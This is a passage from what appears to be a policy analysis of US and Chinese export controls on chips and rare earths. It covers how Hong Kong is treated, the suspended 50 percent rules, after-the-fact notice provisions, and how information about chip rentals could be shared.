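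Hong Kong needs its own line for similar reasons. The US chip rules treat it as part of China, but the Chinese term for "foreign" in Notice 61 also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a translator's note. A Hong Kong exporter therefore needs a permit, just as a foreign exporter would. Officials could record "Hong Kong, China" so that readers can count it in China's total or separately.

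Neither country's 50 percent rule is in effect. China suspended its October controls in November 2025, and on November 9, 2026 extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) links the pause to the controls on products made overseas. The American Affiliates Rule is suspended until the same date.

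Under Notice 61, foreign exporters also do not need a permit to send controlled goods for emergency medicine or disaster relief, but they must email the ministry within ten working days after the export and promise that the goods will not harm China's security or interests. The Treasury likewise accepts notices after a deal has closed. Both governments therefore already use notice after the fact for some transactions they are willing to allow, although under these rules each receives its own notices and shares them with nobody.

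Sharing information would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Chinese groups have a particular reason to rent abroad, because US controls keep the best chips out of China, so Beijing would probably disclose more than it learned and might want something in return. Under MIRI's draft, chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval as long as officials could track them. Washington could offer similar treatment for rentals that providers report accurately. For now it considers remote access licenses case by case, and Chinese customers have no assurance that disclosing their ownership would help them get one.
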